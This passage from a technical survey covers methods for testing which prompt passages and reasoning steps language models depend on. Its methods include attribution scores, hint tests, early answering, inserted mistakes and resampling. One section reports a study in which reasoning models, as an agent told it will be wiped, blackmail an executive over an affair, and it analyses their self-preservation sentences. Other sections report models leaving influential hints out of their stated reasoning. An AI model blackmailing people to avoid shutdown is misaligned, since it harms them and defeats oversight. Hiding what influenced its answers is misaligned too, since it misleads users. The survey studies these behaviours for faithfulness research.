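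Cohen-Wang and colleagues also regenerated answers, but for a different purpose. They kept only the sentences that ContextCite scored highest and had Llama-3-8B answer again. On two sets of questions, the new answers matched the correct ones better on average. The researchers think the model had often found the right sentences the first time but misread them because of distracting text nearby.

This improvement means some answers must have changed even though the model lost only sentences with lower scores. A sentence can therefore contribute little to the original answer, by ContextCite's measure, and still help determine which answer the model gives.

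Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, compared the two ways of scoring directly. Attribution methods need a number, so the researchers tried several ways of converting an answer into one. One was the average log-probability of the original answer. The others had the model write a new answer and measured its similarity to the original. One of these similarity measures, BERTScore, uses another language model to match the words of two texts by their meaning in context.

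They applied these measures to summaries of news articles and to answers to questions about a paragraph. Scores based on log-probability clearly differed from those based on newly generated text. The cosine similarity between the log-probability scores and those from a similarity measure that relies on a summarisation model was about 0.61 in one setting and 0.78 in another. A value of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores followed the same pattern.

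The measures that use new text did not fully agree with each other either. The passage rankings from BERTScore and the summarisation-based measure had correlations of 0.75 for the summaries and 0.83 for the questions. Some of the disagreement between rescoring and regenerating therefore comes from how we compare two texts.

In practice, the choice made less difference than these figures suggest. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked parts of the prompt and measured the effect in three ways, two of which compared a new answer with the original. Rankings based on log-probability did well on all three, so a researcher can often use rescoring to find passages whose removal changes what the model writes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available.

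A survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company found a different preference. Between 55% and 60% thought that scores based on BERTScore better explained how the model had produced a summary, while about 35% chose log-probability. But the participants could not see what the model had relied on, so the survey measures how convincing an explanation looks. Scores based on new text may simply better match what readers notice in a summary.

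Pan and colleagues report both kinds of result for the same removals. Their method, CAMAB, uses earlier trials to choose which passages to keep in each new one, instead of choosing at random. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best slot machine without wasting too many coins. They compared CAMAB with ContextCite and with SHAP, which estimates how much each passage adds on average across many combinations of passages.

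The table shows the effect of removing the top-ranked sentence from HotpotQA prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, after each method had used 40 calls to the model. A good method should produce a large drop in log-probability per token and a low similarity between the new answer and the old one.

| Method | Drop in log-probability | Similarity of new answer (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| CAMAB | 0.521 | 0.509 |
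| SHAP | 0.475 | 0.562 |
| ContextCite | 0.429 | 0.601 |
| Random choice | 0.024 | 0.803 |

Both tests rank the methods in the same order here and in most of the other comparisons, but they disagree when the methods are close. Either test can therefore separate a good method from a bad one, but neither can show which of two good methods is better. With 100 calls and the top three sentences removed, SHAP produced the larger drop in log-probability (0.704 against 0.693), but CAMAB changed the new answers slightly more (a similarity of 0.429 against 0.440). With Qwen2.5-7B, SHAP beat ContextCite clearly on log-probability and lost to it narrowly on similarity.

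The last row of the table shows a weakness of regenerating. Removing a random sentence barely affected the probability of the original answer, yet the new answer's similarity to the original was only 0.803, where an identical answer would score 1. Some of the removed sentences will have mattered, but much of the difference is probably rewording. For summaries of news articles, the similarity was lower still, at 0.734. A similarity score therefore means little until we know how much the answers vary when nothing important in the prompt has changed.

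### When the model already knows the content

A model's stored knowledge, like a duplicate document, can hide the effect of deleting a passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a command works in an old version of a programming library. The prompt includes documentation that answers the question, but the model may already know the answer, in which case the documentation gets a low score. Software that discards low-scoring passages would then remove the evidence the user needs to check the answer.

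The researchers trained models on a known set of texts. They built a dataset of 1,987 questions, called WMDP-Cyber++, from the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Each question comes with six passages, three from texts used in the extra training and three from texts left out of it. GPT-4o combined the six passages into one smoothly written document, with instructions to keep the facts and add none.

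Instead of measuring the probability of the original answer, the study measures how often the model answers correctly. It compares the model's accuracy with all passages, with none, with only the top-ranked ones, and with all but the top-ranked ones. Two ratios summarise the results:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

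necessity = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions right with no passages, 60% with all of them, 56% with only the top one and 52% with all but the top one. The top passage's sufficiency is then (56 − 40)/(60 − 40) = 0.8, and its necessity is (60 − 52)/(60 − 40) = 0.4. Both ratios become unstable when the passages hardly help, because the denominator is the gain from having all of them.

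This test regenerates the answer but compares it with the correct answer instead of the original, which avoids the problem of rewording. But it can't trace a wrong answer to the passage that caused it, which ContextCite aims to do, because accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another.

The study compared ContextCite and AttriBoT with two other methods. TokenShapley scores individual tokens using the model's internal states, and TracLLM searches long prompts for the passages with the largest effects. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. The first two columns of figures use only the top passage and the model before the extra training. The third shows how similar each method's rankings were before and after that training, where 1 means identical. The last column is the linear datamodeling score on a different dataset, TyDi QA, which has the model answer questions about Wikipedia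 articles.

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Agreement of rankings | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| TokenShapley | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

ContextCite does best when we judge it by rescoring, and TracLLM does best when we judge it by the accuracy of new answers. The comparison isn't exact because the datasets differ, but it fits the study's argument that measures based on log-probability favour methods that work the same way. The linear datamodeling score tests how well a method predicts the effects of random deletions, which ContextCite also uses to fit its scores.

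Duplicate information shows up in the necessity column, where every value is well below the corresponding sufficiency value. In the clearest case, Qwen3-32B got the full benefit of the document from TracLLM's top three passages alone, but lost only 44% of that benefit when they were removed. The remaining passages together evidently supplied much of what it needed.

The rankings changed considerably after the extra training, with agreement between the old and new rankings of 0.34 to 0.56 across all methods and models. Scores also fell for the three methods that use the probability of the answer. The study treats this as a fault, arguing that a passage that supports an answer should keep its score whether or not the model also knows its content. That is reasonable if the scores are meant to show users where to find the evidence, but scores meant to show what this model needed to answer should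 change when it learns more. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the second view, and describe a low score for a supporting passage as possibly unintuitive but correct when the model relied on its own knowledge.

The study also tested rules, such as the equal-share rule described earlier, for telling the two kinds of passage apart by their scores. The best rule was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The labels record which texts the researchers used for training, not which source the model drew on for a given answer. Even so, a useful method should have done better than chance at recognising what the model had just been taught.

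Overlap of this kind can make both tests fail. More samples or a better measure of similarity won't help, because deleting text from the prompt leaves the knowledge in the weights. Detecting the problem in the study required a copy of each model from before the extra training, which someone testing a finished commercial model usually doesn't have.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can limit the problem by planting information that the model would be unlikely to produce without it. In a hint test, a researcher asks a question with and without a hint towards a particular, often wrong, answer. If the model gives the hinted answer only when the hint is there, the hint influenced it. The researcher can then check whether the model's output mentions this influence. Because the researcher knows in advance which answer to look for, comparing the two answers only requires checking whether each one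 matches the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used such tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), an early demonstration that models leave influential cues out of their written reasoning. Later studies found the same omissions in models trained to reason at length. These models mention misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turned the hint test into a method, CREDIT, for training models to report what their answers depend on. They first label each hint by having the model answer once with the hint, then four times without it. The hint counts as influential if the first answer matches it and at most one of the other four does. It counts as non-influential if the first answer doesn't match it, or if at least three of the other four do. If the first answer and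 exactly two of the others match, they discard the case.

Suppose a user writes "I think the mill closed in 1932, but I'm really not sure" and the model answers "1932". The model then answers the question four more times without the user's suggestion. If none of those answers is 1932, the original answer depended on the suggestion. If all four are 1932, the model would have given that date anyway, and the user can treat the original answer as independent confirmation. The original reply looks the same in both cases, so the model needs to tell the user whether it relied on the suggestion.

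Zhou and colleagues tested eleven leading models on 1,708 questions with suggestions from users. Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". They measured balanced accuracy, the average of how often the model named a suggestion that was influential and how often it left out one that was not. A model that always says "none" scores 0.50, and so does one that always names the user's suggestion.

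The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most of them rarely named the suggestion when it had influenced their answer. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% of these cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 1%. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of these cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, naming the suggestion in 55% of the cases where it had been influential and 23% of the cases where it had not.

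Zhou and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, changing only the last line so that it agreed with the label. This training raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86 on a test set of 105 questions. On the 1,708 questions that the leading models had answered, it rose from 0.53 to 0.79, which is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the training examples, the trained model scored 0.50, so learning the format of the last line wasn't enough to explain the gain.

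Part of the improvement could come from the model naming the user whenever its answer agrees with the suggestion, a shortcut that requires no knowledge of influence. Zhou and colleagues found that this rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89 overall, because models seldom give the same wrong answer as the user by coincidence. They therefore looked separately at the answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule can score at most 0.50. On those answers, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on the test set, so it had learned more than the shortcut.

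Training helped Qwen3-8B only partly with kinds of hint it had not seen. The full training covered suggestions from users, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI. The trained model also did better with users who claimed to be experts, which was a new type of hint. But when an answer was placed in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, its score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. An earlier version trained only on suggestions from users became worse at recognising the influence of tools, apparently because it had learned to name either the user or nobody.

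### Dependence and internal reliance

Zhou and colleagues stress that their label measures dependence, not internal reliance. A hint counts as influential if the answer would have been different without it. The model might also have used a hint that didn't change its answer, for instance to confirm an answer it had already reached. That hint would count as non-influential.

Rescoring can detect some of these cases. If a suggestion raises the probability of "1932" from 0.8 to 0.99, removing the suggestion lowers the log-probability by about 0.21. At least three of four new answers generated without it would usually still say 1932, so CREDIT would usually label the suggestion non-influential. But rescoring also measures dependence, though on a finer scale, so it misses a source when the model could have given the same answer from memory with equal confidence.

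The label also misses some changes. Suppose the model would have answered 1931 on its own, but a user's wrong suggestion of 1923 leads it to reconsider and answer 1932. The suggestion changed the answer, but it counts as non-influential because the new answer isn't 1923. Comparing the answers with and without the suggestion would have caught the change.

Dependence is the right thing to measure for a user who wants to know whether the model's agreement adds any evidence, but it is less suitable for one who wants to know how the model reached its answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. When the stakes are high, they recommend rerunning the model without each source, which can catch a false report of independence.

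## When a reasoning step is tested, should the later steps be kept or written anew?

A reasoning step is harder to test than a passage in the prompt, because the model wrote everything after the step with that step in its context. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, the model must work out what share of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own at least four TVs, given that 30% own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model repeats the two percentages, multiplies 0.24 by 0.3, gets 7.2% and picks option D.

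Suppose a researcher changes the 24% in the reasoning to 20%. If the later sentences are kept, rescoring "D" will probably show little change, because those sentences still contain the multiplication of 0.24 by 0.3 and name option D. If the model is forced to answer right after the changed step, it has to do the multiplication without writing it down. If it rewrites the later sentences, it may arrive at 6% or correct the mistake.

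Keeping the later steps measures only the direct effect of the altered step, which is often small. In experiments described in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), removing or changing one step and leaving the rest intact had no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps.

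### Cutting the reasoning short and adding mistakes

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried both other designs on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled 100 chains of thought, averaging only four sentences each, and then recorded the probability of each option.

The forced-answer test described earlier, which the researchers call early answering, also includes a cut before the first sentence. In their adding-mistakes test, a separate model writes the wrong sentence, and the original model continues from there. The researchers judged at least 80% of these mistakes plausible.

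For both tests, they plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the reasoning came before the cut or the mistake. They summarised the result as the area over this curve, which is zero if the answer never changes and larger if the answer depends more on the reasoning. The last column of the table shows how much reasoning improved the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

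| Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
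| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The tasks rank in almost the same order on both tests. The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, most of which it could answer without reasoning. But its reliance didn't simply follow the gain in accuracy, since reasoning often changed the answer on LogiQA while barely improving accuracy.

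Adding mistakes gives the larger area in every row, but the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from regenerating the later steps instead of forcing an answer. The interventions also differ, because cutting the reasoning only removes information, while a mistake adds something false that the model may build on. Sampling new reasoning can also change some answers even without an inserted mistake.

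Multiple-choice options can also hide a change. In the TV example, a mistake of this kind led the model to 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, although the nearest option was 7.2%, the original answer. If it had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the reasoning had reached a different result.

### One edit, read in two ways

A fair comparison of the two readings needs the same edit for both. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) made such a comparison in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason at length. They chose 90 points in its reasoning on maths problems at which the model, if made to answer right then, answered correctly. At each point they inserted a sentence in which the model appears to notice an error and names a wrong answer as the right one.

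When they forced an answer right after this sentence, it was correct only 32.2% of the time, and 64.4% of the answers were the wrong one just named. When they let the model continue, its final answer was correct 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The edit therefore had a large effect on forced answers but almost none on regenerated ones.

This reverses the 2023 results, where the regenerated test showed the larger effect. The inserted sentence named a final answer, which is easy to copy when the model must answer at once. The model also had up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning in which to check it, whereas the 2023 model usually wrote a few sentences. So if a regenerated answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the edited step, or it may have checked the step and rejected it.

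Zhou and colleagues also give a formula for the gap between the two readings. Let *c*ₜ be the probability that a forced answer after step *t* is correct, and *v*ₜ the probability that the model will end with the correct answer if it continues. When the reasoning ends, the two are equal, because the answer available at that point is the final answer. It follows that

*v*ₜ − *c*ₜ = the expected sum of all later changes in *c*

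Forced and regenerated answers are therefore equally accurate at a given point only if the remaining reasoning is expected to correct wrong answers as often as it spoils right ones. The same formula holds for the probability of any particular answer, right or wrong.

Unlike *c*, the probability *v* averages over everything the model might write next, so its expected change at the next step is always zero. If the model is certain to write a particular sentence next, writing it doesn't change *v*, though it may change *c* sharply.

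Without a misleading sentence, the gap between the model's forced answer and the answer it reaches by continuing can be small. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points in the small model's reasoning where its forced answer was correct, and let it continue four times from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points. Most of the disagreement between forced and continued answers should therefore arise earlier, before the model has worked out the answer.

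### Computations or plans

Bogdan and colleagues made the closest direct comparison of the two readings on unedited reasoning. They used a larger model of the same family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, which gave the 20 reasoning texts mentioned earlier. The texts averaged 144 sentences, so running 100 rollouts per sentence takes more than 14,000 rollouts for a typical text. This much computation limits how widely the method can be used.

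Their forced-answer importance compares the forced answers just before and just after a sentence. If *F*ᵢ is the distribution of forced answers after sentence *i*, then

forced-answer importance = D(*F*ᵢ₋₁‖*F*ᵢ)

Their counterfactual importance compares the final answers of the two sets of rollouts described earlier. *A* is the distribution of answers with the original sentence, and *A*′ is the distribution when the model writes a sentence with a different meaning in its place:

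counterfactual importance = D(*A*′‖*A*)

To apply the condition about meaning, the researchers use a small language model to turn the original sentence and its replacement into lists of numbers, then measure how similar the lists are. They discard rollouts in which the similarity is 0.8 or more, the median in their data. Without this filter, a sentence could look unimportant merely because the model had reworded it. The filter applies only to the replacement sentence, and *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a removed idea often reappears later.

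The researchers had GPT-4o sort the sentences by function. Computations had the largest average effect when measured with forced answers, while plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking (such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier"), ranked highest when measured with regenerated answers.

For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Rollouts become much more accurate from that point, but forced answers do not, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. It reaches 419,430 in sentence 32 and works out the 19 digits some sentences later.

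The following table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming that every answer is either 19 or 20.

| Sentence | Forced answers of 19, before and after | Forced-answer importance | Rollouts ending in 19, without and with | Counterfactual importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to convert the number | 5%, 5% | 0 | 30%, 90% | 1.03 |
| Computation that gives 19 | 5%, 95% | 2.65 | 90%, 90% | 0 |

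The answer requires the computation, but the plan has already made the computation very likely. If the model writes something else at that point, it will usually do the computation a little later. In the terms used above, the plan raises *v* and leaves *c* unchanged, and the computation then raises *c* to *v*.

Forced answers are useful for finding the line where the model worked out its answer, perhaps to check the arithmetic. Regenerating the later steps is better for finding the decision that sent the model towards that answer, or the place where a different sentence would have led it to another one. The model's plan can have a low forced-answer score, so a reader who ignored every low-scoring sentence could easily miss it.

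Ten problems are a small sample, and the researchers picked ones where the model's success was uncertain, so single sentences could affect the outcome. They found a similar pattern with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the same problems, but this is weak confirmation because both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and may reason in similar ways. Counterfactual importance is also noisy for computations. The model often rewrites them in much the same form, so few rollouts pass the filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates from fewer than about ten rollouts are unreliable.

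### Steps that seem to do nothing

The difference between plans and computations matters for claims that much of a model's reasoning has little effect on its answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) make such a claim using rescoring. To test a step, they slightly change its numbers, cut the later steps, add a phrase that prompts an answer, and measure the new probability of the answer the model gave after its full reasoning.

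They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second version deals with the problem of duplicates, such as an earlier step that already contains the result. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two effects, ignoring their signs:

score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters. The researchers call such steps decorative. Most of them were intermediate calculations, which can be consistent with the finding that calculations have the largest effect on forced answers. Calculations are very common, making up about a third of the sentences that Bogdan and colleagues studied, and a few with large effects could raise the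 average even if most have none.

A useful step can still get a low score. The plan in sentence 13 of the binary problem would probably score close to zero, because a model forced to answer at that point would rarely give 19 with either the original plan or an altered one. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher, as we would expect if the test fails to detect the effect of early plans.

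The model also kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed and it answered from the rest. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need those steps once it has the others, but it doesn't show whether the model would have written the remaining steps without the removed ones.

### Rescoring as a training signal

A score for each step can also serve to train a model. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replace a step with an irrelevant fact from a related subject, which the model first rewrites to fit the style of the reasoning. The score of step *i* is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer *a* to the question *q*:

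*s*ᵢ = log P(*a* | *q*, *r*) − log P(*a* | *q*, *r*⁽ⁱ⁾)

where *r* is the original reasoning and *r*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the reasoning after the change. In the main version, the model rewrites all the later steps before the researchers rescore the old answer, so the design combines regenerated reasoning with a fixed answer. The researchers also report a version that keeps the later steps, and one that inserts no fact but cuts the reasoning just before the step.

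For training, they took the reasoning the model wrote after a step was replaced with an irrelevant fact, and kept the examples that scored between 0.5 and 8. Below that range, the model had usually ignored or corrected the fact, and above it the text was usually incoherent. They trained the model on the text that followed the fact, not on the fact itself, and added the correct answer to the examples with higher scores.

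The table gives the average score of models trained only to answer correctly, followed by the score after LIFT training. GSM8K and SVAMP contain arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require combining facts.

| Model and questions | Later steps kept | Later steps rewritten | Step and later steps cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.10 → 1.63 | 1.16 → 1.71 | 3.95 → 5.32 |
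| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 2.05 → 2.82 | 1.04 → 2.01 | 2.91 → 4.55 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.43 → 0.75 | 0.58 → 1.33 | 3.47 → 4.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 0.36 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.98 | 1.93 → 3.95 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.35 |

The first two columns of scores use the same replaced step and the same way of reading the result, so comparing them shows what difference the later steps make. Swaroop and colleagues expect keeping those steps to give lower scores, since a final step that calculates the answer can override an earlier change. Most of the table fits this expectation, but Mistral-7B's scores on SVAMP were higher with the later steps kept, perhaps because the model often repaired the reasoning when it could rewrite them. Cutting the reasoning short gives the highest scores in nearly every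 case, because it usually removes the line that states the result.

Training raised every score in the table. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, though Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 50% to 41%, with error margins that don't overlap. When they left out the correct answers during training, scores rose further but accuracy fell sharply, to 24% for Mistral-7B on the same questions.

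A higher score may not mean more faithful reasoning. One question states that raves are upbeat and funerals are somber, then asks whether it would be unusual to play rave music at a funeral. Replacing any step in the untrained Qwen3-4B's reasoning had no effect on its answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the answer was predetermined, but the facts in those steps are also in the question, so the model could have read them there. After training, the average score was about 3, meaning that an irrelevant sentence made the correct answer about 20 times less probable. In every training example, such a sentence had disrupted the reasoning, so the model may have learned to be easily distracted. The gains when the reasoning is cut are evidence against this explanation, because cutting inserts nothing irrelevant.

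### Checking the tests themselves

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the reasoning text with changing the model's internal state. They gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that require looking up a chain of invented names. When they changed a name in the reasoning and let the model continue, it gave the answer implied by the new name in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal state at that name with the state from a run with the other name, it gave the answer implied by the other name in 76.9% of cases.

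They conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its stated steps. But part of the gap may come from the limits of the internal method. That method changed the answer only 83% of the time when applied to the original fact in the prompt, on which the answer certainly depends.

To check a faithfulness test directly, a researcher needs explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produced them by giving two copies of a model different false beliefs. One copy treats Rihanna as a researcher, and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first copy. For that copy, a good test should score the researcher explanation higher than the lawyer explanation, which guessing would do half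 the time.

The experiment covered four kinds of question and two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. On simple facts like this one, early answering identified the right explanation 75% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B but 42% of the time for Gemma-2-9B. On the other questions, its success rate ranged from 29% to 50%. The success rate for adding mistakes ranged from 41% to 60%.

These figures use the change in the answer's probability. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether Qwen2.5-7B's answer changed, the early-answering test's score on the simple facts fell from 75% to 3%, and the adding-mistakes test's score fell from 49% to 7%. They conclude that probabilities make better tests, but their scoring exaggerates the difference because it counts ties as failures. Two explanations tie when neither changes the answer after being cut or altered. Probabilities almost never tie, but even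 with them the adding-mistakes test did no better than chance on those facts.

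## Do edits to a model's reasoning show how it reasons when left alone?

Letting a model rewrite its later steps avoids one distortion, but the model still starts from a step that the researcher chose. It might never have written that step itself, so its reaction may show how it handles odd text instead of how it normally reasons. It may also restate or correct whatever the researcher changed, which makes an unchanged answer hard to interpret.

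### Sentences the model would not write

*Thought Branches* calls an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To see how much this distinction matters, the researchers used a scenario in which an AI agent called Alex reads a company's emails. Alex learns that the chief technology officer plans to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. For each of four open reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts for every sentence.

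They then inserted sentences that might deter the model, for instance by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or taken from another model's reasoning or the same model's reasoning in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning. The table gives the percentage of insertions that had each effect on the text that immediately followed, for the blackmail scenario and for a similar experiment on maths problems.

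| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Blackmail: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

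In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones. Both kinds of sentence changed the models' plans almost equally often, but their effects on the final decisions differed far more. Off-policy sentences mostly left the blackmail rate nearly unchanged, while some on-policy ones eliminated blackmail. A new plan may differ from the old one only in method. In one example, the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led a model to stop thinking about the officer's passcode and consider telling his colleagues about the affair.

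On-policy sentences may also work better because they are more specific. The handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere, while the model's own "However, that's speculative" refers to an idea it has just generated. The researchers also let an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's log-probabilities, and these still had less effect than resampled ones. Making a sentence probable is evidently not enough to match the effect of resampling, but the result doesn't show whether the advantage comes from the wording or from the fit with the preceding thought.

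In maths, the models ignored handwritten sentences least often and their own resampled sentences most often. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context. So we can't assume that off-policy edits always understate the effect of a reasoning step.

Foreign text can affect a model's reasoning even when the content is unchanged. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, and checked 100 of the paraphrases by hand. Of the seven edits they tried, paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently. Normally about 15% of the models' sentences expressed doubt, but after a paraphrase only about 8% did. For three of the nine models, the reasoning also became about 60% shorter. The paraphrases had removed phrases like "wait" and "let me check", and the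 models continued in the same confident style. A researcher who saw only the loss of accuracy might wrongly attribute it to a change in content.

### Ideas that come back

*Thought Branches* introduces a measure called resilience to deal with ideas that reappear after being removed. The software resamples the reasoning from the chosen sentence onwards and looks for the new sentence closest in meaning to the old one. If the two are similar enough, it resamples again from the new sentence. Resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives.

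The study combines this with a stricter version of counterfactual importance, the measure that compares final answers with and without a sentence. The stricter version uses only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

importance++ = D(*A*″‖*A*)

Here *A* is the distribution of outcomes with the original sentence, and *A*″ is the distribution over rollouts in which the idea never appears.

The researchers applied both measures to sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival." These had the lowest resilience of any type in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003; a fall in the blackmail rate from 60% to 56% would give about 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher, although all types had roughly the same ordinary counterfactual importance. Inserting extra sentences about self-preservation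 also barely changed the blackmail rate.

The researchers suggest that these sentences are rationalisations more than causes of the blackmail. They call this a null finding and warn that it doesn't settle whether the models act from self-preservation, because they examined only text and a model's internal state may differ from what it writes. The motive could also remain after "My primary goal is survival" is deleted, because the model still has the emails about the wipe and the prompt's instruction to consider what its situation implies for its ability to continue pursuing its goals.

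Using only rollouts in which a removed idea doesn't return can also bias the result, because it selects rollouts by what the model wrote after the change. Suppose 60% of rollouts end in blackmail whether or not we remove a sentence announcing the plan. The model nearly always states its plan before acting, so the idea returns in 90% of the rollouts that end in blackmail but only 10% of the others. If we keep only the rollouts without the idea, those that end in blackmail make up 6% of the original total, and those that don't make up 36%. The blackmail rate among the kept rollouts is 6/42, or 14%, and importance++ is about 0.45, even though removing the sentence didn't change the overall blackmail rate.

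Stating the plan may cause the blackmail, but the model might also settle on blackmail for some other reason and then state the plan. The selected rollouts would look the same either way. The procedure in *Thought Branches* reduces this problem by resampling from the point where the idea returns instead of discarding the rollout. Some bias remains because the procedure still excludes rollouts that contain the idea after the maximum number of rounds. This bias should be smallest for ideas that disappear easily, so the low scores for self-preservation are more reliable than the high scores for plans.

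### Following, correcting or silently dropping an edit

When the final answer stays the same after an edit, the new reasoning may show why. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted a reasoning step that misstates the options of a multiple-choice question, either by shifting the labels one place or by altering the option the model had chosen. Six open models then wrote the rest of their reasoning, and another model judged whether they had openly corrected the mistake. The researchers counted a response as faithful if the model corrected the mistake and kept its conclusion, or left the mistake uncorrected and changed its conclusion to match.

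On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the models' average faithfulness ranged from 46% to 58%. On simpler factual questions, it ranged from 49% to 68%. Faithfulness also varied with the wording of the step. On GPQA, it was 29% to 46% when shifted labels were presented as a routine check of the options, and 40% to 69% when the change was introduced as a "reliable external correction". In one unfaithful case, the inserted step listed option B as 9% and option C as 19%. QwQ-32B's output didn't mention the conflict and gave the answer as "B) 19%", using the original labels.

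In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) made a larger edit. For each of 7,186 problems in areas such as maths, programming and law, OpenAI's o3 wrote a subtly flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed this argument at the start of the reasoning and had twelve open models write the rest of the reasoning, an explanation and an answer. They counted only cases where the argument opposed the conclusion of the model's own reasoning.

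To count as faithful, a response had to be consistent, meaning that the model could depart from an earlier conclusion only if it identified what was wrong with that conclusion. The model's original response had to be consistent too, and the injected argument had to change the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer. By this measure, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful.

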